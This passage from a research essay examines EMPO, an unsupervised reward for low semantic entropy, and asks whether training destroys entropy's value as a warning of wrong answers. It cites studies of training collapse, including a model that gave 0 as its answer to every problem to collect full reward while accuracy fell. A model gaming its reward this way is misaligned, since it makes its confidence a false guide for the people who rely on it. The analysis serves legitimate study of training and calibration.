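| Model and test | Before training | Five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | Rewarding correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, mathematics | 28.1% | not tested | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, mathematics | 30.7% | not tested | 48.1% | 46.8% |
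| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

EMPO did nearly as well as training with correct answers, and slightly better on mathematics. But on MMLU-Pro, putting five worked examples in the prompt achieved most of the gain without training. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from bringing out abilities the base models already had. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after finding that, with enough attempts per problem, the untrained model solved about as many problems as the trained one, and sometimes more.

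Rewarding low token entropy during training can also improve reasoning, as *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such training helps only if the base model already gives good solutions a useful probability and tends to be more confident when it is correct on the questions at hand.

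### Whether the reward destroys the warning

A model can earn the full EMPO reward by giving the same answer to a question every time, right or wrong. If training made the model in the withholding example always give its main answer to each question, every entropy would be zero. Its accuracy would still be 70%, but withholding answers above an entropy threshold could no longer raise it to 86%. Zhang and colleagues recognize this risk and skip questions whose entropy is very high or already very low.

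He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They prove that, under certain assumptions, rewarding a model for agreeing with its majority answer makes it converge on the majority answer it started with. If each round of training doubled the odds of that answer, a model that answered "Sydney" 60% of the time would do so 75% of the time after one round, 86% after two and 92% after three. Real training shifts the odds in the same direction, but in smaller steps.

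In experiments with Qwen3 1.7B, training on the majority answer initially matched training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Four rewards based on the model's token probabilities also failed eventually, some by encouraging very short or repetitive text. He, Zuo and colleagues group EMPO with these methods but did not test it.

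In extreme cases, the model gives every problem the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a model that worked out the correct amount of sugar for a solution, 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. All its samples agreed, so it received the full reward both times.

Collapse depends on the number of training problems. He, Zuo and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a bias shared by all problems, such as a preference for the answer 0. With more problems, the answer to each one takes longer to settle, so the shared bias has more time to grow. In simulations with two possible answers per problem, collapse began at roughly

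$$\lambda^2 N G = 2.6$$

Here *N* is the number of problems, λ is how strongly the shared bias affects each one, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less certain. If the model initially gives its preferred answers a probability of 0.62, *G* is 0.51. Collapse then begins at about 500 problems for λ = 0.1 and about 125 for λ = 0.2. In a small transformer, removing the shared bias prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse.

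Small training sets preserve a model's accuracy better than they preserve semantic entropy's value as a warning of errors. He, Zuo and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. Its accuracy on other tests improved, but it became more consistent in its wrong answers to those 32 problems, so semantic entropy would have become a worse guide to its errors on them.

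The damage may be avoidable. In Zhang and colleagues' training run on 20,000 questions, semantic entropy fell steadily while accuracy rose, with no collapse. The damage also may not be specific to this reward, since rewarding only correct answers can make a model overconfident too, though it never rewards a wrong answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proves that, without a term that preserves entropy, the best strategy under a reward for correctness alone is to put all the probability on one correct response.

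Adjusting the temperature can also repair some overconfidence from self-training. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, doing so without labels reduced one training method's calibration error from 0.147 to 0.094. The model's confidence then ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 after standard self-training. This repair works only if the model's confidence still varies between answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a model that learned to state a confidence of about 70 for nearly every answer, so rescaling could not produce a useful ranking.

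The objection is convincing for long training on many problems, but nobody has shown how well semantic entropy still signals wrong answers after a short run of EMPO. Zhang and colleagues report lower entropy and higher accuracy, but not whether the remaining entropy still separates right answers from wrong ones. Measuring the AUROC of semantic entropy on new questions before and after training would answer this.

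Other uses of semantic entropy put less optimization pressure on it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it to order training questions from easy to hard instead of rewarding low values. Yu and colleagues' calibration reward strengthens the warning but requires labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the model's majority answers became less accurate before training collapsed, and using labels to exclude the wrong ones kept training stable.
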